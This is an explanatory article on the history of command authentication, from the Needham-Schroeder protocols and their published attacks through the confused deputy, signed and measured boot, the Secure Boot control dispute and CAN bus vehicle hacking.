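# Authenticating Commands Between the Components of Computing and AI Systems

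## 1978 to 1992: how programs came to prove who sent a message

Command authentication is a check by one component of a computing system that a command comes from its claimed source. In practice it goes together with a check that nobody has altered the command on the way. A large system has many parts that send each other commands, such as services on a network, controllers in a car, processors and accelerators in a server, or language models and the software tools they call. Outsiders can often reach the wires between those parts, so the receiver has to judge a command by the contents of the message. Computer scientists worked out the basic methods for networked computers between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. The work started with a pair of protocols in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (Needham and Schroeder, 1978), published from Xerox's research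 centre in Palo Alto. Later designs for cars, chips and AI systems reuse most of these methods.

Suppose a controller in a waterworks sends a pump the command "open valve 3". The pump shares its network with other machines, so its software has to check four things before acting. Authentication is the check that the command comes from the controller and not from another machine using the controller's name. Integrity means that nobody has altered the command since the controller sent it, for example by changing valve 2 to valve 3. Freshness means that the message is new and not a recording of an earlier command, which would be genuine and unaltered but could still cause a flood if replayed. Authorization is the decision whether the controller may open valve 3. The pump should refuse a genuine command to open the valve if it comes from a machine that is only in charge of the cooling fans.

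*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) distinguishes authentication, which answers "Who said this?", from authorization, which answers "Who is trusted to access this?" In its model, a piece of code called the reference monitor controls access to each file, device or process. It compares the source of a request with an access control list, which names the sources that may make such a request. To use the list, the monitor needs a reliable way to identify the source. The operating system provides one on a single computer, but a network has none by default.

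The difficulty of the problem depends on what the opponent can do. Needham and Schroeder assumed an intruder who can put a computer on every communication path and can therefore alter, copy, replay or invent messages. They granted that this assumption might seem extreme but called it the only safe one for a designer to make. For the pump, it means assuming that the intruder controls the network.

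### What each tool proves

A cryptographic hash turns a message of any length into a short value of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find another message with the same value. Needham and Schroeder called this value a "characteristic function"; Lampson and colleagues called it a "digest" and gave 64 or 128 bits as typical sizes, which designers have since lengthened. If the pump already has the correct hash from a source it can trust, it can verify a command's integrity by computing the command's hash and checking that the two match. This check doesn't work with an unprotected hash sent alongside the command, because an intruder who changes the command can compute a new hash to go with it.

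A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag computed from a message and a secret key. If a waterworks controller and a pump share the key, a correct tag proves that a holder of the key produced exactly that message, but not which holder. The pump could have made the tag itself, so after an accident the owner of the waterworks can't use it to show an investigator that the controller gave the order.

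A digital signature can prove to a third party who sent a command. The controller signs the command with a private key that no other machine holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Needham and Schroeder justified signatures with the example of someone who receives instructions from a superior and needs to keep them as evidence that he acted properly. But public-key encryption was slow. Lampson and colleagues estimated that well-built shared-key encryption was roughly 1,000 to 5,000 times as fast, so designers usually kept public keys for small messages and for setting up a shared key, which then protected most of the traffic.

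To check the controller's signatures, the pump must have the controller's public key and not an intruder's. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name, issued by an authority whose own public key the pump already has. Because the authority's signature protects the certificate, any unprotected database can store it. Another certificate cannot protect the authority's own key, and Needham and Schroeder pointed out that an intruder who can plant a false value for that key can impersonate the authority. Somebody has to install the key by a trustworthy route, which in later systems came to mean building it into the hardware.

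None of these methods detects a replayed recording, because its tag or signature is still valid. To detect replays, the pump can send the controller a nonce, a number it uses only once, and the controller includes it in the authenticated command. The pump can then conclude that the controller made the command after the pump sent the nonce. This requires an extra exchange of messages, which a counter avoids. The controller raises a number with every command, and the pump rejects any number that isn't higher than the last one it accepted. This shows that the pump hasn't acted on the command before, but not that the command is recent. An intruder can hold a command back for an hour and then deliver it, if the pump hasn't accepted a newer one in the meantime. The pump must also keep the count through a power cut.

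### Five messages and a stolen key

The controller and pump need a shared key before any of this can start, and a network of a thousand machines would need about half a million keys if every pair had its own. Needham and Schroeder proposed an authentication server that shares one long-term key with each machine and makes a new key for each conversation. In the notation below, A is the controller, B is the pump and S is the server. Ka and Kb are the long-term keys that S shares with A and B respectively. K is the new conversation key, Na and Nb are nonces, and braces mean encryption under the key that follows them.

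```
1.  A → S:  A, B, Na
2.  S → A:  {Na, B, K, {K, A}Kb}Ka
3.  A → B:  {K, A}Kb
4.  B → A:  {Nb}K
5.  A → B:  {Nb − 1}K
```

In message 1, which is unencrypted, A asks S for a key to talk to B. Each item in S's reply, message 2, prevents a particular attack. If S left out B's name, an intruder could change "B" to "X" in message 1, and A would end up in a private conversation with X without detecting the switch. If S left out Na, an intruder could replay an old message 2 and make A reuse an old key. The inner package is for B, and A can't read it. A forwards it to B as message 3. Only B and S can decrypt this package, which gives B the key K and the name of the machine that wants to use it.

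At this point A and B are in different positions. A has seen its own nonce come back with K, so K is new. B has contributed nothing to message 3, which might be a replay. B therefore sends a nonce under K and waits for a related reply. The subtraction in message 5 keeps an intruder from simply echoing message 4. (Encryption here has to expose tampering as well as hide content, which it doesn't do by itself. Lampson and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a checksum added to the text before encryption, and warn that getting it right takes some care.)

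Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco found the flaw in 1981. Suppose an intruder recorded message 3 of a conversation last year and has since obtained that conversation's key, perhaps from a discarded disk. In the attack, as described in course slides from UT Austin, the intruder sends B the old message 3. B decrypts it, finds K and the name A, and sends a nonce encrypted under K. The intruder has K, so it decrypts the nonce, subtracts one and replies. B has now completed the protocol normally and will open the valve if the intruder tells it to, even if the controller has been switched off the whole time. *Authentication Revisited*, a later note by Needham and a co-author, restated the criticism that an enemy with one compromised conversation key and one copied message could go on posing as the originator indefinitely.

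The attack required neither a broken cipher nor a stolen long-term key. The handshake in messages 4 and 5 shows B that the other end holds K now. B also needed to know that S had made K recently, and message 3 contains no evidence of that. Needham and Schroeder came close to seeing this when they remarked that, without the handshake, B could rule out a replay only by remembering every key A had ever used.

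Denning and Sacco repaired the protocol by adding a timestamp. The server writes the time T into both layers of message 2, so that message 3 becomes {K, A, T}Kb, and B refuses it if T is too old. A stolen key is then useful only while its timestamp counts as recent. Needham and Schroeder had deliberately kept timestamps out of their interactive protocols because they require a reliable source of time across the network. Denning and Sacco thought it was enough for clocks to agree to within about a minute. But security now depends on the clock, since anyone who can set the pump's clock back can make it accept an expired message. In *A Note on the Use of Timestamps as Nonces*, Neuman and Stubblebine (1993) reported that most production authentication services had adopted timestamps and that the practice had raised security concerns.

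Later work by Gavin Lowe, recorded in the protocol collection of the French computer science laboratory LSV, showed that the repair also leaves a small gap. An intruder who copies message 3 and delivers the copy straight away gets it accepted a second time, because T is still recent. This hardly matters for a request to read a file, but it does for a command such as "run the pump for ten minutes", so Lampson and colleagues required that a channel carrying commands deliver each one at most once. The 1978 paper had already described a remedy in its section on electronic mail. The receiver keeps a register of message sources and timestamps, rejects duplicates, and discards each entry once its timestamp is too old to pass the time check.

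Kerberos, an authentication service from MIT's Project Athena, brought this line of work into everyday use. Steiner, Neuman and Schiller, in *Kerberos*, observed that a workstation on an open network cannot be trusted to identify its users correctly to network services, and had a third party identify them instead. *The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)* (Kohl and Neuman, 1993) names Needham and Schroeder's protocol, with Denning and Sacco's modifications, as its basis. When a user logs in, the authentication server issues a "ticket-granting ticket" and a session key, which it encrypts under a key derived from the user's password. The workstation presents that ticket to a second server to get a ticket for each service it wants. A ticket is message 3 of Needham and Schroeder's protocol with a lifetime added. The workstation sends the ticket with an authenticator, a statement with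 a very short lifetime that ties the ticket to one network connection.

Lampson and colleagues objected that application programs using Kerberos typically authenticated the connection at the start and then, "rather unrealistically", treated the connection itself as secure. A pump built that way would check the controller's credentials when the connection opened and then obey any command that arrived on it. Kerberos still spread well beyond MIT. Kohl, Neuman and Ts'o, in *The Evolution of the Kerberos Authentication Service*, described the extensions it needed for environments unlike MIT's, and Neuman, Yu and colleagues (2005), in *The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)*, replaced the 1993 specification.

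### Seventeen years in plain sight

Needham and Schroeder's other protocol uses public keys. Four of its seven messages only fetch those keys. In the other three, A sends B a nonce and A's name, encrypted under B's public key; B returns that nonce with one of its own, encrypted under A's public key; and A returns B's nonce. This exchange appears to prove each party's identity to the other. Only B can decrypt the first message, so whoever returns A's nonce should be B, and only A can decrypt the reply, so whoever returns B's nonce should be A.

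Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed that the conclusion about A doesn't follow. His intruder, I, is an ordinary member of the network with whom A willingly opens a session. PK stands for a public key:

```
A → I:           {Na, A}PKi
I, as A → B:     {Na, A}PKb
B → A, via I:    {Na, Nb}PKa
A → I:           {Nb}PKi
```

The intruder can't decrypt B's reply, so it forwards the reply to A. A takes it for the next step of its session with the intruder, decrypts it and sends back Nb, encrypted with the intruder's key. The intruder then sends Nb to B, and under the protocol's rules, B now accepts that it is talking to A. Lowe noted that if B is a bank, the intruder can include both nonces in a message asking B to move £1000 from A's account to the intruder's.

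The protocol fails because B's reply omits B's name, even though the encryption is sound and A and B both follow the rules. If the reply included "B", then A, who is expecting a reply from I, would see the mismatch and stop. Lowe cited Abadi and Needham's design principle that a message should name any principal whose identity matters to its meaning. Needham and Schroeder had included such a name in message 2 of the shared-key protocol and explained what goes wrong without it, but they left the name out of the reply in the public-key protocol.

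Needham and Schroeder's paper describes an intruder on the wires, while Lowe's intruder also has a legitimate identity that A chooses to talk to. That is a fair defence of the paper, but the attack still matters to anyone running a system, since a single compromised machine in the waterworks is such a participant. Needham and Schroeder had also warned at the end of their paper that protocols like theirs were prone to "extremely subtle errors" that normal operation would be unlikely to reveal, and had asked for techniques to verify such protocols. A year after publishing the attack, Lowe supplied one for this case in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996). He used FDR, a program that checks a model of a system against a specification, to discover the attack and to show that the corrected protocol was secure for a small system. He then proved that if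 the small system is secure, systems of any size are too.

### Whose command is it?

A protocol of this kind gives the receiver a key and a name, but on a real network the name doesn't identify everything involved in sending a message. When a user asks a file server for a document, a program sends the request on the user's behalf. That program runs on an operating system, on a workstation that the user has logged into.

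Lampson and colleagues, then at Digital Equipment Corporation, built a small logic to keep track of this. They used "principal" for anything that can be the source of a statement, including people, machines, programs, groups, and channels such as a wire or an encryption key. Only a channel can make a statement to a computer directly. Other principals rely on the relation "speaks for", written ⇒. If A ⇒ B and A says something, the receiver may proceed as though B had said it. "Says" is a technical term that covers a signed file two weeks old as well as a live message. In this notation, message 3 of the shared-key protocol, {K, A}Kb, becomes "Kb says K ⇒ A", which means that the long-term key Kb is the source of the statement that the new key K speaks for A.

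The handoff rule produces new facts of this sort. If A′ speaks for A, and A′ says that B speaks for A, then B speaks for A. A principal can therefore appoint others to speak for it, and they can appoint more. With a few rules about roles and delegation, this is enough to derive the paper's example, in which a user called bwl runs an accounting program on a workstation, WS, under the Taos operating system and asks a server for the file "foo".

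1. *From key to machine.* The certification authority signs the statement Kws ⇒ WS, where Kws is the workstation's public key. The server already accepts that the authority speaks for every name it registers, so the handoff rule gives Kws ⇒ WS.
2. *From machine to program.* At start-up the workstation makes a new key pair with public key Kn, gives the private half to Taos, and signs the statement that Kn speaks for "WS as Taos", meaning the machine in its role of running Taos. A machine may always speak for itself in a narrower role, so the handoff is valid. Taos then gives the accounting program a channel of its own, which speaks for "WS as Taos as Accounting".
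3. *From program to user.* At login bwl's key signs a delegation to the workstation. The program's channel now speaks for "(WS as Taos as Accounting) for bwl". The delegation lapses after about 30 minutes unless a temporary key renews it, and the workstation forgets that key when bwl logs out.

The server's list allows "SRC-node as Accounting for bwl" to read foo. SRC-node is a group, and this workstation belongs to it when running Taos. The request matches, so the server grants it.

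The logic treats the program as a particular program on a particular machine acting for the user bwl, rather than as bwl. The server can therefore let the program read the accounts while refusing a game that bwl starts on the same workstation. The workstation can check the program's identity by computing a digest of its code before running it and looking for a certificate for that digest.

Each link is only as trustworthy as the principal behind it, so a corrupted Taos could attribute any request to bwl. Lampson and colleagues accepted this and assumed that some components were trustworthy, including each machine's hardware and local operating system. They called these components the trusted computing base, and part of the logic's appeal is how much it leaves out of this base. Even if the network, the certificate database and the storage for signed messages all misbehave, the worst result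 is that the server refuses a request it should have granted. *Authentication in the Taos Operating System*, by Wobber, Abadi and others in the group, reported an implementation that checks credentials by the formal rules of such a logic, efficiently enough for a substantial community of users.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

A system can correctly identify who is making a request and still authorize the wrong action. The standard example comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes events about a decade earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The staff had given the compiler permission to write to files in that directory so that it could record statistics on how customers used the programming language. A customer could also name a file to receive debugging output. The same directory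 held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

One customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Authentication would not have helped, because the operating system had already identified the compiler correctly and applied its rules correctly. Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler can't refuse every file outside the customer's own directory, because customers have good reasons to name such files. It can't refuse every file in SYSX either, since someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. Refusing BILL by name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and programmers would have to revise the compiler whenever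 someone added one. The code was correct until the staff gave the compiler its extra permission.

Hardy concluded that the compiler acted with authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to keep them separate. A program in this position is called a confused deputy. A maintenance service at the waterworks could easily become one if it may open every valve and takes requests from many other machines. If it passes on a request under its own key, the pump receives a fresh, unaltered and authorized command with a valid signature, even if the machine that sent the request had no right to open the valve.

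Tymshare first tried a system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing which of its two authorities to use for each request. Some applications soon needed more than two, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. Delegation in the logic of Lampson and colleagues resembles the hat switch in that a program acting for a user must quote that user explicitly, so that it doesn't use the delegated authority by mistake. This helps if the programmer remembers, each time the program accesses a file, whom the program is acting for.

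Hardy's answer was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file, and the customer would pass the compiler another for the debugging output instead of a file name. A customer with no right to write to BILL would have no such capability to pass, and the compiler would not have to determine whose authority applies, because each capability carries its own. Unix already offers something similar. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of course slides, reworks the case so that the program that launches the compiler opens the debugging file with its own limited authority and passes the open file to the compiler. A process can't gain access to an open file by guessing its number; it has to inherit the open file or receive it from another process.

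It took longer to settle whether capabilities really differ from access control lists or only store the same table of permissions another way round. Rajani, Garg and Rezk modelled both in a small programming language in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, and proved them fundamentally different. They also gave what they describe as the first formal definition, in a setting of that kind, of when a program is free of confused-deputy attacks. In the 2020s, designers of AI agents took up capabilities again, attaching them to pieces of data. Hardy's version still relies on the deputy's code being correct. A programmer has to correctly write the two lines that make the compiler send statistics through one capability and debugging output through the other.

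### The receiver in all of these papers

All of this work relies on the receiver in the same way. Needham and Schroeder assume that each principal has a secure environment in which to compute. Lampson and colleagues define a program as "something that obeys a specification", and this definition lets a digest of some code stand for a role on an access control list. Lowe's repair works because A follows the protocol's rule to stop when it finds the wrong name in a message. Even Hardy's compiler executed its code exactly as written.

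The pump belongs with them. Its program has a branch for "open valve 3", and its programmers decided what that branch does before any controller sent the command. If the code is correct, text that arrives over the network can only select a branch and fill in a valve number. It was therefore reasonable to put so much effort into establishing who sent a message, because once the pump had the sender's identity and the list of permissions, the code determined what it would do next.

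## 1997 to 2012: signed and measured boot

All of this fails if the pump is no longer running its intended program. An intruder who replaces that program can make the pump skip the signature check and open any valve. Replacing the controller's program is worse, because the new program can use the controller's key. Every command it signs passes the pump's checks for authentication, integrity and freshness, and nothing in the message shows that an intruder wrote the code that sent it.

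The workstation of Lampson and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by computing a program's digest before running it. But the operating system computed the digest, so its own code had to be sound too. When a machine starts, its firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the hardware) loads a smaller program, which loads the operating system. Designers of secure systems often ended this chain of dependence by counting all the start-up code as part of the trusted computing base, which meant that nobody checked it. In 1997, Arbaugh, Farber and Smith's *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture* called this a false and unnecessary sense of security. It proposed AEGIS, a way of starting an ordinary IBM-type PC in which users take only a small part of the firmware on trust.

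### Each stage checks the next

A PC of that time started by running the BIOS, the firmware on its motherboard. The BIOS tested the hardware, ran any code it found on expansion cards, and loaded a short program called a boot block from the disk. The boot block loaded the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each program jumped to the next one without checking it. In AEGIS, the running program hashes the next one and verifies the hash against a stored signature before every jump.

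| Level | Contents | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A small part of the BIOS, with signatures, public keys and recovery code | Nothing |
| 1 | The rest of the BIOS and its settings | Level 0 |
| 2 | Code on expansion cards | Level 1 |
| 3 | The boot block, and a second one if the system needs it | Level 1 checks the first, which checks the second |
| 4 | The operating system kernel | The last boot block |
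| 5 | User programs | AEGIS leaves this to the operating system |

The paper writes the ideal sequence as a recurrence, in which L is a level, I is true if that level is intact, and V is the check that one level performs on the next:

```
I₀   = True
Iᵢ₊₁ = Iᵢ AND Vᵢ(Lᵢ₊₁)
```

A level counts as intact only if it passes its check and every level below it is intact, since a corrupted boot block could accept any kernel. Designers call this sequence of checks a chain of trust and its starting point a root of trust. Level 0 computes a checksum of itself, but this catches only faults in the memory chip, because an intruder who could rewrite level 0 could also rewrite the checksum. AEGIS therefore relies on the assumption that an intruder can't or won't replace the motherboard or the BIOS.

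Arbaugh and colleagues had not finished their prototype, but they estimated from benchmarks that the checks would add only 0.17 seconds to startup even on a 90 MHz Pentium, with most of that time spent hashing the kernel.

A machine that only displays a warning when a boot check fails may go on to run malicious code. If it stops, anyone who can corrupt a few bytes can disable it, which is a serious weakness in a network switch or a pump. AEGIS instead fetches a clean copy of the failed component from a memory card in the machine or from a trusted computer on the network, and restarts. It also rejects any expansion card or operating system that has no stored signature. The AEGIS paper lists this as a benefit because it keeps the machine's configuration fixed until an administrator changes it.

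PC makers adopted signature checks through UEFI Secure Boot, but without AEGIS's recovery scheme. UEFI, the Unified Extensible Firmware Interface, is the industry standard for the firmware that succeeded the BIOS. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) dates the feature to the standard's 2006 edition. *The Secure Boot Journey* (jathanism, 2013), a set of notes on a talk by the Linux developer Matthew Garrett, dates only driver signing to 2006 and the checking of boot images to 2008.

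Under Secure Boot, the firmware checks drivers, the code on expansion cards and the bootloader before running them. The bootloader then has to check the kernel, and some kernels also check the drivers they load. The NSA warns that a machine set to start quickly may skip checking components that it uses often or that haven't changed, so a PC can have Secure Boot on without checking everything.

Secure Boot doesn't check the firmware that performs its first checks. Phones, games consoles and many later PCs do this with a boot ROM, a small program that the manufacturer fixes permanently in a chip along with the vendor's public key or a hash of it. The boot ROM uses the key to check the first piece of replaceable firmware, which checks the bootloader, which checks the kernel. Neither an intruder nor the vendor can alter the boot ROM with software, so the vendor can't correct a flaw in the boot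 ROM of a chip already made.

### Recording what ran

Secure Boot is a form of signed boot, in which the machine runs only approved code. In measured boot, the machine runs any code, but first records a hash of each component, called a measurement. The University of Oxford's 2011 blog post *secure boot gone viral* describes measured boot as letting anything load while preventing it from disguising its identity.

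The record has to be kept where the software it describes can't alter it, or a malicious kernel could delete its own entry. PCs keep it in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip with its own keys. An industry group, the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), published the first specification in 2000, and IBM's ThinkPad laptops had such a chip from 2002, according to *‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003), a critical account by a Cambridge computer scientist. The chip only answers requests and can't control what the processor runs, as Safford (2002) stressed in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*, in which the IBM researcher, speaking for himself, rebutted such criticism.

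Measurements go into the chip's platform configuration registers. Software can't write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only submit a measurement, which the chip combines with the register's existing value:

```
new = H(old || measurement)
```

H is a cryptographic hash and || means that the chip joins the two values end to end. Suppose the register starts at zero, and m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the measurements of the firmware, the bootloader and the kernel:

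```
P₁ = H(0  || m₁)
P₂ = H(P₁ || m₂)
P₃ = H(P₂ || m₃)
```

Suppose a toy version of H multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. If the register starts at 0 and the measurements are 12, 35 and 81, it goes to 12, then 19 (from 119), then 14 (from 214). If an intruder changes the bootloader so that its measurement becomes 36, the register goes to 12, 20 and 21, even though the kernel is unchanged. If the original programs load in a different order, with the kernel's 81 before the bootloader's 35, the register ends at 90.

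The toy function is too weak for real use. By the time the register holds 20, the intruder's bootloader is running and can submit any number as the kernel's measurement. If it submits 74, the register returns to 14 and the tampering disappears from the record. With a cryptographic hash, the intruder can't feasibly find a measurement that does this, and the register doesn't go back to zero until the machine restarts. Each stage has to measure the next one before handing over control, because a malicious kernel that measured itself could submit the hash of a good one.

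The owner can use the registers without involving another machine. Safford described how the chip can "seal" a key, such as the key to an encrypted disk, to a register value and release it only when the register holds that value again. If a thief starts the laptop with a different operating system, the register holds a different value and the disk stays encrypted. Measured boot can therefore protect data from unapproved code, even though it lets that code run. However, a legitimate update also changes the register, and the owner then has to seal the key again.

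### A remote attestation

Attestation lets one machine report its measurements to another. Suppose a management server at the waterworks will give the controller a signing key only if the controller is running approved software. The exchange goes like this:

1. The server sends the controller a nonce.
2. The controller passes the nonce to its TPM and asks for a quote. The TPM signs the nonce and the current register values with a private key that software can't read.
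3. The controller sends the quote to the server, along with an event log, an ordinary file that lists the components that loaded and their measurements, in order.
4. The server checks the signature and the nonce. A quote that an intruder recorded before tampering with the controller would contain the wrong nonce.
5. The server repeats the register calculation, using the measurements in the log. If someone has removed, changed or reordered an entry, the result won't match the quote.
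6. The server compares each measurement with its reference values, which are the hashes of the versions it accepts, and decides whether to send the key.

The log needs no separate protection because the server can detect any change to it by checking it against the quote. A register value alone shows only that something differs, so the server uses the log to see whether the difference is an updated driver or an unknown bootloader. Designers later used much the same exchange between the processors and accelerators inside a single machine.

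The server first needs evidence that the signing key belongs to a real TPM and not to a program imitating one. Each chip has an endorsement key for this, but the key only helps if someone, such as the manufacturer, has recorded or certified its public half. Safford reported that IBM had never recorded any, because no customer had asked, so owners could use those chips to seal files but not to prove to a stranger that the chips were genuine. Because the endorsement key uniquely identifies a machine, the chip protects privacy by making separate identity keys for signing quotes, and an authority of the owner's choice vouches for them.

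The server must also trust the code that takes the first measurement. No code runs before it to measure it, so a corrupted version could submit the correct values for an approved system and then start a different system. The server also relies on whoever supplied the reference values, and on the chip and its wiring, although Safford said the designers had not tried to protect the TPM against someone with physical access and the right tools.

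Even with all of that, the quote describes only what the machine loaded. If an intruder later takes over the running kernel through a bug, the registers don't change. A matching hash also doesn't show that the program is free of such bugs. A compromised controller could also forward the nonce to a healthy one and return that controller's quote as its own, much as Lowe's intruder forwarded B's challenge to A. The usual defence is for the quote to cover the connection's key as well as the nonce.

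### Who signs for a PC

Secure Boot needs a way to decide whose signatures count. The firmware keeps four stores of keys and hashes for this:

- The allowed list (db) holds certificates and hashes for code that may run.
- The forbidden list (dbx) holds certificates and hashes for code that may not run, including code that a vendor signed and later found to be flawed.
- The key exchange keys (KEK) belong to parties that may change the allowed and forbidden lists.
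- The platform key (PK) belongs to the party that may change the key exchange keys. There is only one on each machine.

The firmware checks the forbidden list first. According to Microsoft, this list takes precedence when an item appears in both. If the code matches nothing in either list, the firmware blocks it. The firmware doesn't use the platform key or the key exchange keys for this decision, because they only authenticate changes to the stores.

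A change to one of these lists is itself a command, and Hansen Partnership's *The Meaning of all the UEFI Keys* explains that the sender must supply a signature from a suitable key. A 2011 revision of the standard added timestamps. The firmware compares the timestamp on a replacement list with the one on its current list, so an intruder can't restore an old forbidden list that lacks the latest entries.

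PC makers install these keys in the factory. The standard doesn't name a central authority, as Garrett pointed out on his blog, mjg59, so each maker could have chosen its own keys. A small operating system project would then have had to approach every maker. Microsoft had enough influence to avoid that problem. In 2011 it announced that PCs would need Secure Boot on by default to earn Windows 8 certification, and it required makers to include its key. Garrett concluded in another post that Microsoft's was the only key developers could effectively count on finding in every PC.

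Other developers therefore went to Microsoft for signatures. Before submitting any code, they had to open a developer account, accept a legal contract and buy a certificate from Verisign to establish their identity. *Need more info* (Edward M, 2012), a message to the Fedora Linux mailing list, quoted the project's plan to do this for a one-off fee of $99. The plan called this probably the "least worst" option because it was cheaper than any realistic alternative, worked on a wide range of hardware and gave Fedora no privileges over other distributions.

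Most Linux distributions adopted an arrangement in which Microsoft signs a small bootloader called Shim instead of every kernel. Shim has its own lists of allowed and forbidden keys. Distributions can add their certificates to the allowed list and sign their kernels themselves. The firmware checks Microsoft's signature on Shim, and Shim checks the distribution's signature on the kernel.

### The dispute over control

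*Protecting the pre-OS environment with UEFI*, posted by Mangefeste on a Microsoft blog in September 2011, justified the scheme as protection against malware that loads before the operating system and can disable antivirus software before it starts. The certification rules barred programs from switching Secure Boot off, because malware would otherwise do that first, but PC makers could give the person at the keyboard a setting to do so. The Oxford post agreed and argued that Linux users needed the same protection. Its author disclosed that Microsoft had paid his expenses at several events and that his university had received payment for materials he wrote for the Trusted Computing Group, the TCPA's successor.

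The opposing argument predates Windows 8. Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, began his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?* by asking whom a computer should take its orders from. He objected to a chip whose keys are kept secret from the computer's owner, because software companies could use the chip to decide which programs run and which files open. He called this "treacherous computing". Anderson likewise wrote that the specification would transfer ultimate control of a PC from its owner to the authors of its software.

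Anderson's argument was largely economic. A law firm might receive protected documents from a thousand clients, and would then need each client's permission to move them to a competing word processor. The firm could switch the chip off, but it would lose access to the keys for the documents. In Anderson's view, the chip secured the PC for software suppliers and the film and music industries, with the user as the enemy. He attributed a milder view to Roger Needham, the co-author of the 1978 protocols, who had gone on to direct Microsoft's research in Europe. Needham's example was that it is reasonable to stop a car's owner from changing the odometer reading before a sale.

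Safford replied that the critics had confused the TCPA chip with copy protection and with Palladium, a separate and more ambitious Microsoft project. The chip had no list of approved software. Owners could disable it, and they could load or delete every key except the endorsement key. He also argued that a chip with so little protection against physical attack made no sense as a defence against its owner. He was right about the chip IBM was selling, but Anderson was mostly worried about what vendors would build on top of it, which the chip's specification couldn't determine.

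Secure Boot made the dispute more urgent. In September 2011, Anderson wrote on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security blog, that the older design would at least let a PC run Linux, though without the keys for protected media, while mandatory signed boot would stop an unauthorized system from running at all. Microsoft responded within days that customers remained in control and showed a tablet with a setting to disable Secure Boot, but it let manufacturers decide whether to offer that setting. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Trusted Computing 2.1* (2011) answered that most users wouldn't opt out even if they could. It added that a government might compel Microsoft to sign something.

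Owners can keep the protection without depending on the vendor if they can install their own keys. Arbaugh had asked for this in 2002, in a critique of the TCPA that Safford also answered. The Windows 8 rules later required x86 PCs to allow it. Garrett explained on mjg59 that an owner could delete every key that came with the machine, including Microsoft's, and install new ones. The waterworks could then sign its own controller software and have the firmware reject everything else, even Windows.

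The rules didn't extend this right to devices with ARM processors, such as Windows tablets. In *Fedora ARM and SecureBoot*, Garrett (2012) opposed supporting a platform on which users couldn't run the software they chose, even though Fedora could have obtained a signature. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Secure Boot* warned that Microsoft could extend the restrictions to other kinds of device whenever it wanted. Garrett had a similar concern about PCs, whose owners had this right only as long as Microsoft kept requiring it.

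Anderson's worst case did not happen on PCs, where the default settings accept many mainstream versions of Linux. But he seems to have been right about the defaults. The NSA wrote in 2025 that most owners find Microsoft's decisions about what to trust sufficient, and it publishes separate instructions for organizations that want to decide for themselves.

Owner-installed keys also don't prevent remote attestation. The TPM records the contents of all four Secure Boot stores in one of its registers, so a PC with its owner's keys produces a different value from one with the factory keys. A remote service can refuse the PC for that reason alone. In a 2015 postscript, Stallman called the TPMs of the day harmless because the attempt to use them for this kind of remote check had failed. He withdrew that judgment in 2022, when a newer TPM supported attestation and a Google service was already using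 the technique on phones. He noted that some banking apps would no longer run on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android that some owners had installed.

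## 2010 onward: authenticating commands between controllers in cars

Signed boot can keep the intended program on every computer in a machine, but it doesn't tell one of those computers which of the others sent a message. Cars had this problem for decades. A modern car can have hundreds of small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), which run the engine, brakes, locks, radio and other parts. Most of them exchange messages over the Controller Area Network (CAN), a shared pair of wires. Wagner, Basels and colleagues (2025) write in *CAIBA* that engineers developed CAN in the 1980s assuming that a vehicle was physically isolated, and that security was not one of their goals.

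### A message with no sender

A CAN message, or frame, has the following fields in its basic format:

| Field | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | Marks the beginning of the frame |
| Identifier | 11 | Gives the type of message and its priority |
| Flags | 3 | Distinguish kinds of frame |
| Length | 4 | Gives the number of data bytes |
| Data | 0 to 64 | Up to eight bytes of content |
| Checksum | 16 | Reveals transmission errors |
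| Acknowledgement | 2 | Lets receivers confirm that the frame arrived |
| End | 7 | Marks the end of the frame |

The frame has no field for the sender's address. Its identifier describes the content; for example, one number might mean "wheel speed" and another "braking request". Every ECU on the wires receives every frame and picks out those whose identifiers its program uses. The identifier also determines which frame goes first if two ECUs start sending at once. A 0 on the wires overrides a 1, so the frame with the lower identifier gets through and the other ECU waits.

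The checksum detects errors caused by electrical noise but not forgery, since any ECU can compute it. Foster and Koscher (2015) noted in *Exploring Controller Area Networks* that a receiver on this bus cannot verify who sent a frame. If the radio sends a frame with the identifier for a braking request, the brakes handle it like any other braking request. The only access control in such a car is the wiring, which determines the other ECUs that each ECU can reach.

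### From the laboratory to a recall

In *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*, Koscher and colleagues (2010) showed on a 2009 model-year car that messages sent over its internal network could stop the engine, disable the brakes, or brake individual wheels, whatever the driver did. Critics of this and similar work replied that an attacker would need close physical access to the car.

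Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, answered that criticism by remotely taking control of some physical functions of an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* described a test drive in which the two researchers gained wireless access through the touch-screen entertainment system, cut the transmission and later shut down the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch.

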